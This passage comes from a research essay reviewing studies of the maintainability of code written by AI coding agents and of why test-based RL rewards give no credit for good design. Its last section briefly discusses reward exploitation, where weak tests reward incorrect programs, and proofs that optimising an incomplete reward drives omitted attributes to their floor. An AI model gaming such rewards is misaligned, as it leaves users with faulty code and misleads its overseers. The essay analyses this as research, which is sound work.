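Other comparisons favour the models. Xu and colleagues took 200 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and compared programs by 11 models with human solutions submitted before 2020. They conclude that model code tends to be more maintainable, but their results are more mixed. In Python, 7 of the 11 models scored higher than the human code on the index. For C and C++, the paper gives two versions of the index, and 6 models scored higher than the human code on one and 10 on the other.

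The Python scores are too low for the formula that the paper labels standard, which would give the human code about 90, but they fit the 100-point variant that adds points for comments. That variant probably explains the best result in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72.6 against 60.8 for the human code. Claude's programs had more logical lines and a much higher average complexity (9.4 against 2.6), but about three times the rate of comments. With the formula without comments, the published averages reverse the order, giving roughly 53 for the human code and 50 for Claude's.

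Xu and colleagues also did not require the models' programs to work. They submitted a few programs by six models to the contest site, and only 7 of the 18 written from scratch were correct. Incomplete programs are often shorter and simpler than correct ones, which counts in their favour.

The same problem affects the study by Santa Molison and colleagues, which counts code smells, patterns that suggest code will be hard to understand or change. The cleanest code came from a version of GPT-4o they fine-tuned on 240 problems and their solutions. SonarQube found almost nothing wrong with its answers to introductory and contest problems, but only 7 of the 15 solutions they ran were correct. On introductory problems, the odds of a code smell were 3.57 times as high for ordinary GPT-4o, given a plain request, as for human authors. On harder problems the difference was not statistically significant.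 Santa Molison and colleagues concede that the human authors may have cared only about getting the right answer.

Sun and colleagues found a large advantage for human code on real projects. They ran another analyser, CodeQL, on patches for 17 tasks that three models had all solved. The human patches triggered 30 maintainability recommendations, while each model's patches triggered between 414 and 423. But at least 360 of each model's recommendations came from a single rule, which reports cyclic imports, where files depend on one another in a loop. Cyclic imports are a real structural fault, because nobody can safely change one file in the loop without considering the others.

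The count is still hard to trust. DeepSeek's 17 patches added about 40 lines in total, so 420 recommendations would mean more than ten for each added line. CodeQL presumably reported the same few loops many times. Without that rule, each model has roughly 50 to 60 recommendations, compared with 30 for the human developers.

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things:

| Study | Human code used for comparison | Measure | Result |
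|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Months of changes to Python projects | Index, variant not stated | Human code better than all 20 models' |
| Sun and colleagues | 17 small fixes to Python projects | CodeQL recommendations | Human code better than all 3 models' |
| Xu and colleagues | Python contest solutions | Index, apparently with comments | 7 of 11 models better |
| Xu and colleagues | C and C++ contest solutions | Two versions of the index | 6 or 10 of 11 models better |
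| Santa Molison and colleagues | Python practice and contest solutions | SonarQube code smells | GPT-4o worse on easy problems, no clear difference on hard ones |

Task size probably matters most. A contest solution is a few dozen lines that its author may never read again, so neither the author nor the model has much reason or room to organise it well. Each SWE-CI task involves at least 500 lines of source code changes by developers who expected to keep working on the project, so the human code is much harder for a model to beat.

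The results also depend on the programming language. In Xu and colleagues' study, all but one of the models wrote less complex programs than the human contestants in C and C++, but all 11 wrote more complex ones in Python. On complexity alone, the contest results for Python are consistent with SWE-CI, which is entirely in Python. The apparent conflict comes from an index that gives little weight to complexity and a lot to comments.

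Sun and colleagues reviewed 109 papers on the quality of model-written code and found that comparisons with human code gave inconsistent results, which depended on task difficulty, the prompt and the evaluation method. Some static analyses reported low complexity and reasonable structure, while a study that added manual review found code that was wordy or poorly organised. Practitioners in Sun and colleagues' workshops suggested that researchers concentrate on certain qualities partly because existing tools can measure them.

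### Comparing models with one another

The study by Huang and colleagues has no human code for comparison, but it shows how differently the tools can rank two models. These are averages for correct solutions to medium-difficulty problems:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 23.9 | 23.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Comment lines | 0.01 | 16.5 |
| Maintainability Index | 53.2 | 76.0 |
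| Pylint findings | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| SonarQube maintainability issues | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Huang and colleagues computed the index with Radon, a Python tool whose version of the index adds points for comments. The two models' programs are almost equally long and complex, so the 23-point gap must come largely from the comments. Gemini is far ahead on the index but behind on both Pylint and SonarQube. A developer choosing between these models would reach opposite conclusions depending on the tool, even though all the tools worked correctly.

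Counts of findings can also make a minor problem look serious. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, a model from NVIDIA, averaged 44 Pylint warnings in each correct solution to a hard problem, or almost one per line of code, while most models had fewer than two. Such a regular rate suggests a single layout habit, such as unusual indentation, which an automatic formatter could quickly fix.

Longer programs also have more findings. Correct solutions by Qwen3-235B averaged 5.2 Pylint findings on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34. Its code on hard problems therefore looks worse if judged by total findings but better if judged by findings per line.

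In support of the metrics, programs that passed the tests had, on average, a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than programs that failed. This agrees with Kadam's finding that measured maintainability tends to rise with capability, although the relationship was less consistent on LiveCodeBench than on a second set of problems, HumanEval. Huang and colleagues call their results profiles of the models rather than a ranking of quality, and they did not ask developers to read the programs.

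### How well the metrics match expert ratings

A metric with an odd formula can still be useful if its scores match experts' judgements of how hard code is to maintain. Borg and colleagues tested for this match using what they consider the most reliable set of human ratings available, which Schnappinger and colleagues published in 2020. Seventy professional developers from 17 companies made about 2,000 assessments of Java files. Borg and colleagues used the 304 files from open-source projects. At least three experts had rated each file on a four-point scale, and the majority considered 78% of the files maintainable.

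The comparison uses AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen maintainable file better than a randomly chosen unmaintainable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect metric gives 1.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model trained on the ratings | 0.97 |
| CodeScene's Code Health | 0.95 |
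| Number of lines | 0.95 |
| Microsoft's Maintainability Index | 0.89 |
| SonarQube's estimated repair time | 0.86 |
| An average expert, compared with the consensus | 0.83 |
| SonarQube's maintainability rating | 0.60 |

These figures are the best evidence against the second premise. Most of the measures matched the consensus better than the average expert did. The experts disagreed substantially on 17% of the files, so a metric that tracks their majority view may be more consistent than any one reviewer.

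Code Health combines 25 structural warning signs for Java, such as oversized classes and duplicated code, into a score from 1 to 10. At its normal threshold, it flagged 77% of the files that the experts considered hard to maintain, and 89% of the files it flagged were in that group. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the tool and which Tornhill founded, but they report that counting lines gives the same AUC.

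Line count alone also matched the experts' judgements better than the Maintainability Index, which includes line count in its formula. The experts judged about 87% of the files with more than 275 lines to be unmaintainable, compared with about 64% of the files that the index flagged at Microsoft's threshold.

The A to E grade that SonarQube shows users did worst. SonarQube calculates it by dividing the estimated time to fix a file's issues by the estimated time to write the file, at about half an hour per line. One file in the study had five lines of code and three minor issues, with an estimated fix time of 35 minutes. The ratio is 35 ÷ (5 × 30) = 0.23, and anything above 0.2 gets a D, but the experts considered the file maintainable. Of the files that SonarQube graded B or lower, the experts considered only 11% hard to maintain, compared with the 22% expected from choosing files at random.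 The grade has little to do with what developers object to, which also makes the three A grades in Szych and Schwerk's small experiment less surprising.

Repair time and the rating use the same list of issues and differ only in that the rating adjusts for length. The drop from 0.86 for repair time to 0.60 for the rating therefore suggests that much of repair time's apparent success comes from longer files having more issues, although very small files like the one above also distort the rating. Borg and colleagues observe that many of SonarQube's rules are the kind that linters check, such as naming and keyword order, and conclude that these do not reflect what people see as maintainability problems. The second premise therefore holds up well for linters, but it is too strong as a claim about every static measure.

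Even the good results may not carry over to choosing between solutions to the same task, which is what a reward has to do in reinforcement learning. The 304 files came from five projects, including a drawing tool begun in 1998 and a calendar, and varied widely in length. Experts find long files hard to maintain, so length separates the two groups well. But solutions to the same task are often similar in length. For example, the two versions of the `LOG_WARNING` code each have three lines and no branches, and a maintainer prefers one because of what might happen to a different file.

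Borg and colleagues do not report how the measures perform among files of similar length. They call for testing the measures in languages other than Java and for more research on how to account for file size. It will remain unclear how much information Code Health or any similar measure adds to a line count until someone asks developers to rate pairs of solutions that do the same job in about the same number of lines.

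## Whether poorly designed code makes later changes harder

The experts who rated the Java files gave opinions about how hard the code would be to maintain. To test the third premise, that maintainability matters to later work, researchers need to measure what happens when someone changes the code. Several groups have now done this, mostly with agents making the changes.

### Agents that extend their own programs

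*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements changed. The benchmark appeared in March 2026, and a May revision changed its size and results. The May version has 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints.

In one problem, an agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function will have to rework those functions when other languages are added. The agent never sees the tests, and it decides how to organise the program. Each checkpoint starts a new session, so the agent's only record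 of its earlier decisions is the existing code.

Orlanski and colleagues track two measures of structure. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass, where C is cyclomatic complexity and L is the number of lines:

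mass = C × √L

erosion = mass of the functions with C above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and two functions of 25 lines each, both with a complexity of 4. The long function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160 and each short one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so erosion is 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8. Splitting the long function into three, each with five of its 15 decision points, would reduce erosion to zero, whether or not this made the program easier to follow.

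Across 15 models, erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read its command-line options, but the last read seven options by hand, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each.

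For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 for the projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but an agent's step is a whole new set of requirements, while a project's is the interval between two randomly sampled commits. High verbosity can have causes other than neglect. The popular machine-learning library Transformers scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

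The benchmark offers little evidence that erosion makes the next checkpoint harder, which the premise depends on. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02, compared with −0.21 for the number of lines) and a weak correlation with its cost (0.17, compared with 0.50 for the number of lines). Agents did get worse as problems went on. The share of checkpoints at which they passed all the tests of explicitly requested behaviour fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. But later checkpoints may have harder requirements, and the programs are longer by then.

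Orlanski and colleagues also tried to improve the code by changing the prompt. The ordinary prompt only told the agent to solve the task, while an "anti-slop" prompt listed faults to avoid, such as heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and oversized functions.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passing every test | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
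| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

Another prompt, which told agents to plan first and tidy up at the end, had smaller effects on both measures. With either prompt, the code started out better but generally still deteriorated at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code ended better than it began.

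These models can evidently write much less eroded code when asked. If erosion made later changes harder, the cleaner programs should have been easier to extend, yet they passed no more checkpoints and cost more. This is some evidence against the premise, but the prompt may have caused the failures in another way. It told agents to avoid "extra defensive checks", and an agent that takes this advice too far will omit checks that the tests require. One such mistake can count against every later checkpoint, because the benchmark reruns the earlier tests.

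### The same task on two versions of the code

Researchers can separate the difficulty of a task from the quality of the inherited code by giving an agent the same task on two versions of the code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, which contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent carries out the second and third changes twice, once on the code the project's developers had written up to that point and once on the code it had produced itself. The instructions, model and hidden tests are the same both times.

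Pan and colleagues first replayed the developers' own changes and confirmed that each one left the earlier tests passing, apart from a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. Any failure of an earlier test during the experiment must therefore have been caused by the agent's work. They ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced 1,996 pairs of results.

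Agents' completion rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The rate fell in all ten combinations of system and model, by an average of 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third. On the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

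A stricter score requires the agent to complete the new task and leave all the earlier tests passing. On this score, agents succeeded 33.6% of the time when starting from the developers' code and 19.6% when starting from their own, a loss of 14.0 points. Part of this loss follows from the score's definition, because an agent whose first change failed its tests must also fix that failure in the second run to succeed, without being told about it.

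Pan and colleagues therefore divided the tasks by whether the inherited code passed the earlier tests:

| Later tasks | Number | Strict success from developers' code | Strict success from agent's code | Difference in strict success | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Agent's code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
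| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and new task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Agents do worse when they build on their own earlier code than on the developers' code, and almost all of this loss comes from cases where the agents' code was already failing earlier tests. Scored on the new task alone, the loss in those cases was 7.6 points over 1,349 tasks, or about 103 of the roughly 112 tasks lost overall. When the inherited code passed the earlier tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'.

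In one case, the agent's failure on one task carried over to the next. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch from text. The developers' version wrapped the text so that the program could read it like a file, which preserved the line endings. The agent's version split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to add a second way of passing in text. When the agent started from the developers' code, it used their wrapper and passed, but when it started from its own code, it reused its faulty method and failed.

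Some inherited failures didn't involve badly written code. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task, so the next run began with a missing feature. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, where the agent may have written reasonable code that didn't fit the interface the developers' tests required. But Pan and colleagues still found a loss of 4.4 points on new tasks when they counted only code that ran and gave wrong results.

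They conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests, not code that is harder to maintain. For code that passed, they say the results rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point, which is true of the strict score. The score on the new task alone is the more direct measure of whether the code was hard to build on. Its interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, so poor design could still make later changes modestly harder.

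They also tested whether six properties of the earlier change, such as its size or the number of files that depended on it, predicted trouble. None did, but only 36 tasks failed solely on the agent's code, too few to detect anything but a strong effect. Simpler code seems to have helped in tasks where the agent had failed from the developers' code, since it was more likely to succeed from its own if its earlier change was less complex than theirs.

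### Agent-written code that passes every existing test

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, reached a different result with a similar comparison. Their method, CodeThread, takes a task from an existing benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and deletes the bodies of the functions the task concerns, keeping their names and parameters. An agent then fills in the missing code. If the restored code passes all the tests that the original passed, the agent attempts the benchmark's real task on the restored code and, separately, on the human original.

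Four models attempted the tasks. These are the differences in success, in percentage points, between building on agent code and building on human code, for the 406 tasks that all four models could attempt:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
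| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code led to worse results in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the samples are tiny. FeatBench contributes only 16 tasks, and a single task on SWE-bench Multilingual is worth 3.1 points. The average loss over all tasks and models is about 5.5 points, almost the same as in SWE-Maintain, but in these comparisons the inherited code had passed every existing test.

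Patel and colleagues then asked what distinguished the tasks that succeeded only on human code from those that succeeded only on agent code. Differences between the two inherited versions in the usual metrics of cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (which penalises nesting), Halstead volume and length had almost no relationship with the outcome, though the margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate effect. The clearest signal in the inherited code was a change in how it checked its input or handled errors. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high.

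A typical change of this kind looks harmless:

```python
timeout = settings["timeout"]          # stops with an error if missing
timeout = settings.get("timeout", 30)  # uses 30 if missing
```

Both lines do the same thing when the setting exists, so a test that always supplies it passes either way. Suppose the next task is to show users a helpful message when a setting is missing. An agent that catches the error will succeed with the first line but not with the second, because the second never raises the error that would trigger the message.

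In 292 cases only the human version led to success, and in 162 only the agent version did. Patel and colleagues used a judge model to trace 54 of the 292 failures with the agent version to a specific difference in behaviour that had survived from the restored code. They could not explain most of the rest. Some must be due to chance, because each agent ran only once on each version, and random variation alone would produce failures in both directions. If chance caused roughly 162 of the 292 failures, about 130 need another explanation, and the 54 traced failures could be a substantial part of those.

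The design of the experiment may also put agent code at a disadvantage. The original human code contains the bug to be fixed in the real task. An agent restoring the function sometimes avoids the bug, and CodeThread discards these cases because there is nothing left to fix. This removes some cases in which the agent's code was better than the original. For SWE-bench Verified, between 186 and 233 of the 441 tasks remained for each model after the checks. The models may also have seen the human code and the project's later fix in training, which would make the original easier to work on.

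CodeThread also gives agents very little to design. The project's human developers had already decided which functions exist, what they are called and which files they belong in. The instructions for filling in a function list the steps to follow. So the 5.5-point loss is unlikely to come from the kind of structural decision at issue in the billing program or the `LOG_WARNING` task.

### Whether better tests would remove the cost

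These experiments support a serious objection to the third premise. An agent may struggle with inherited code because the code already contains unnoticed bugs. Nearly all the loss in SWE-Maintain occurs where earlier tests fail. In CodeThread, the feature of inherited code that best predicts difficulty is altered behaviour that the tests did not cover. In SlopCodeBench, a direct measure of poor structure barely predicts whether the next change will pass. If unnoticed bugs are the whole explanation, developers who want code that is easy to build on should write more tests and run the old ones after every change. A reward for good design would then address a problem that does no measurable harm. Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later work by keeping tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift".

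The main weakness of the objection is that SWE-Maintain and CodeThread test whether agents' code is harder to build on than developers' code, rather than comparing good designs with bad ones. A finding of no difference could mean that design has little effect on later work, or that the agents' passing code was about as well designed as the developers'. The second explanation is plausible for SWE-Maintain, where the typical developer change affects 17 lines in one file and the typical project has about 1,700 lines. Testing whether poor design makes later changes harder would require setting the same later tasks for two versions of a program that behave identically, one well organised and one badly organised.

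Selection also makes the comparison in SWE-Maintain less informative, because code that passes the earlier tests mostly comes from easy sequences. Agents starting from the developers' code achieved strict success on 54.3% of the tasks in this group, compared with 23.7% of the others. If poor design mainly hinders difficult changes, the tasks in this group would show little of its effect.

The sequences are also only three changes long, which leaves little time for trouble to build up. Poor structure is supposed to have a gradual effect, with each awkward change making the next slightly more awkward. The loss grew from the second change to the third, but accumulating test failures would produce the same pattern. In CodeThread, the average loss was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does). The premise predicts a larger loss for refactoring,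 where structure should matter more, but the refactoring average comes from only 70 tasks.

Better tests also depend on someone knowing what to test. In another SWE-Maintain case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped some names that the old code used. The developers defined replacements once, at the top of the file:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
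    _number_types = (int, float)
    xrange = range
```

The agent instead changed the individual lines that used the old names. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code that relied on the shared definitions. 8 of the 10 tests then failed with the agent's version because the names did not exist. No test of the original behaviour would have revealed the difference, since both versions behaved correctly at the time.

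This resembles the `LOG_WARNING` case, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The newer code came from the developers' history, and they wrote it for a file that had the shared definitions. Anyone extending the agent's version directly would have seen that the names were missing and written something else.

SWE-Maintain and the published runs of SlopCodeBench cover only Python. CodeThread covers ten languages but does not report results for each one. In languages such as Java or C++, a compiler reports undefined names and many mismatched function signatures before the program runs, so it would have caught some of the failures in SWE-Maintain immediately. The balance between hidden faults and poor structure could be different in those languages.

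The objection succeeds against a narrower claim, that bad design causes the problems measured so far in agents' code. The evidence suggests that those problems come mainly from faulty behaviour. These experiments have largely not tested whether bad design causes problems of its own.

### What happens in real projects

Projects that adopt coding agents provide longer histories but lack the controls of an experiment. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For each line, the study recorded whether an agent or a person contributed it, when a later commit changed or removed it, and what that commit was for.

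Overall, later commits changed agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agents' lines, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% lower to 45% higher. However, commits that corrected faults changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, mostly because of bug fixes. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

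This pattern fits the objection fairly well. If agents' code were mainly badly organised, one would expect developers to refactor it more often than human code. The estimated refactoring rate was 25% lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. Teams may be putting off the refactoring, however. Xia and Miller also count how often code changes but don't measure how long each change takes, and maintainability is about the effort per change.

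The maintenance burden increased as agents' code accumulated. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits by human developers alone, so people were doing some of the extra repair work. Projects that merged more changes without review also tended to have a larger maintenance burden from agents' code. This may be because reviewers catch faults that tests miss, but projects that skip review may differ in other ways too. Some of the code classed as human probably had unrecorded AI help, which would make the real differences larger than the measured ones.

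In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined whole projects before and after they adopted the Cursor code editor. They identified 806 adopters on GitHub by their Cursor configuration files and matched them with 1,380 similar projects without such files. Most adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among the matched projects over the same months. Suppose static analysis warnings grew by 50% in adopting projects and by 15% in the matched projects. The estimated effect of adoption would be 1.50 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.30, an increase of about 30%. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed similarly without Cursor. He and colleagues found no significant difference in the groups' trends before adoption, which supports this assumption but does not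 prove it.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared. SonarQube warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by about 42%, and both increases lasted. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

In a second analysis, He and colleagues modelled how many lines a project added each month from its warnings and complexity the month before, using older values of these measures to help separate cause from effect. More warnings and more complexity led to fewer added lines. This is the best evidence in these studies that neglecting code structure slows later work.

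This evidence is still fairly indirect. Lines added are a poor measure of progress, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few. Projects may also slow down after a burst of activity because the planned features are finished or enthusiasm has faded. The model controls for the previous month's output, which removes some of this effect but perhaps not all. SonarQube's warnings also mix suspected bugs and security problems with maintainability issues, so even here hidden faults could be causing part of the slowdown.

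### People and agents as maintainers

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), the only randomised trial in which people made the later changes, did not find that AI assistance made those changes harder. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI help. These participants took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, measured mainly by Code Health, whether or not the program they received had been written with AI assistance. Any advantage for AI-assisted code was small and highly uncertain.

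The trial measures maintainability almost exactly as the standard defines it, by having someone other than the author change the code. But it took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines and answered questions. Developers in the first phase directed the work and could rewrite anything they disliked, so the programs were not what would now be called agent-written code. Borg and colleagues suggest that theirs may be one of the last large studies of developers whom AI had not yet fundamentally affected. The trial also covers only one later change to each program. Like SWE-Maintain, it compares ways of producing code rather than good and bad designs.

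Some evidence links the design of code to how easily humans can maintain it. Borg and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that worse Code Health was associated with higher maintenance costs, more defects and slower progress by developers new to the code. These are correlations, and file length could explain part of them, since Code Health matched expert ratings no better than a line count did.

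No study has given the same pair of programs to both people and agents, so it isn't known whether code that is easy for one to change is also easy for the other. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agents' code but decided that recruiting enough developers was not feasible. Scattered code probably hinders an agent less than a person, because an agent can search every file in a project in seconds and doesn't get bored making the same edit nine times. In the billing program, an agent could find every 0.2 almost at once, although it would still have to work out which ones were tax rates and which were, say, discounts.

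Other features may matter more to an agent. A developer who has worked on a program for years remembers why an odd-looking check is there, but the agents in SWE-Maintain and SlopCodeBench began each task in a new session with only the code to go on. Clear names and accurate comments might therefore help an agent at least as much as they help a person. Long code seems to be harder for both to work with. Length was the best predictor of an agent's costs in SlopCodeBench, and experts judged long Java files hard to maintain.

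Real projects currently need code that both people and agents can change easily. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the later changes to agents' lines, but people made more than half of the bug fixes. Borg and colleagues argue that developers must remain able to change code by hand, whatever its origin. A team that leaves all its maintenance to agents might reasonably disagree, though a person would have to take over if an agent got stuck. A training reward based on how well agents manage later changes would favour code that suits agents, but people might not find that code any easier to change.

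## Why a reward for passing tests gives no credit for good design

The fourth premise is that training on tests and linter reports neglects maintainability. This could be true for three reasons. Well-designed and badly designed programs may earn the same reward (indifference). Good design may use resources that the model could have used to pass more tests (displacement). Or incorrect programs may be rewarded because they pass weak tests (exploitation).

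### Indifference

Many developers train coding models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer gets a score, the advantage, that depends on how its reward compares with the others. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

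Training makes the model more likely to repeat an answer with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat one with a negative advantage. The effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose a model writes four versions of the billing program, and three of them pass all the tests:

| Program | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate in one shared constant | 1 | +0.58 |
| Tax rate written separately in nine functions | 1 | +0.58 |
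| Everything in one 400-line function | 1 | +0.58 |
| Tax rate in one shared constant, with a rounding error | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing program gets (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = +0.58. Training encourages all three equally. It also discourages everything in the fourth program, including the shared constant, because a rounding error elsewhere in the code made it fail.

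If all four programs pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This becomes more common as models improve. With eight answers per group, a model that passes a problem 97% of the time will pass all eight in 78% of groups.

A linter can break these ties. Suppose all four programs pass, but each lint warning lowers the reward by 0.01 and one program has a single warning. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is now tiny, the advantages are again +0.58 for three programs and −1.73 for the fourth. One unused variable counts as much as failing the tests did before. A small linter reward can therefore have a large effect on code, but only on features that the linter checks, and nine copies of the tax rate would not trigger a warning.

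A reward for passing tests would make design steadily worse only if badly designed programs passed more often than well-designed ones. If both pass equally often, training puts no steady pressure on design, and a model might keep the design habits it learned from human-written code. Those habits could still drift as training changes the model for other reasons, though many developers limit such drift by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point.

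### Displacement

Suppose a model can solve a problem with a quick program that passes the tests 93% of the time or a better-organised one that passes 90% of the time, perhaps because reorganising existing code creates more chances to break it. If the model writes each kind half the time, the average advantage is about +0.05 for the quick programs and −0.05 for the organised ones. This favours quick programs only weakly, but it does so throughout training.

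Such a push can add up over many rounds of training. In a simplified form of training, the developers keep the programs that pass in each round and train the model to imitate them. If organised programs pass 90% of the time and quick ones pass 93%, the ratio of organised to quick programs is multiplied by 0.90 ÷ 0.93 = 0.968 each round. Organised programs fall from 50% of the total to 34% after 20 rounds and to 4% after 100. These pass rates are invented, and if they were reversed, the same process would drive out the quick programs.

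Defensive checks are one place where passing and good design might conflict. These two functions calculate an average price:

```python
def average(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

```python
def average(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

The model can't see the tests. If one of them supplies an empty list and expects 0, only the second function passes. If none does, both pass. Unless a test expects an error, the extra check can only help, so training would tend to favour adding such checks wherever they might be useful. But an empty list in a billing program may mean that the prices failed to load, and an average of 0 hides that fault from the program's maintainers. The changes that Patel and colleagues linked to later failures were also of this kind, affecting how code checks its input. That training on tests causes such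 changes is a guess based on the incentives.

Economists studied the same problem in human work much earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid per item may take poor care of the machines. A codebase is much like those machines, because a coding model works with it and leaves it for the next change.

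In the main version of the model, the worker's costs depend only on total effort, so raising the pay for one task draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should weaken the incentive for a measurable task when competing tasks are hard to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. This remedy doesn't transfer well to reinforcement learning, because a model that gets the same reward for every answer learns nothing, whereas a worker on a fixed wage may still do a reasonable job. The nearest equivalent would be to train less on tests. Another of their remedies, having a different worker look after the machines, transfers more easily, since a developer could have a separate agent reorganise the code.

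In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what can happen when an AI system optimises an incomplete goal. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the system's reward covers only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so past a certain point, raising one requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People's utility rises with every attribute, and the reward rises with every attribute it covers.

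They show that if the optimisation settles, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher reward. They also prove a stronger theorem, that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough and the possible states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set. The second condition roughly means that going far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.

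A small example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes the conditions easier to understand. Let x stand for how well a model's code passes tests and y for how well designed it is. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the reward counts only x. Neth works out the cases with a floor of 0, and the last row uses a lower one:

| Starting point (x, y) | Utility at the start | Floor for y | End point (x, y) | Utility at the end |
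|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
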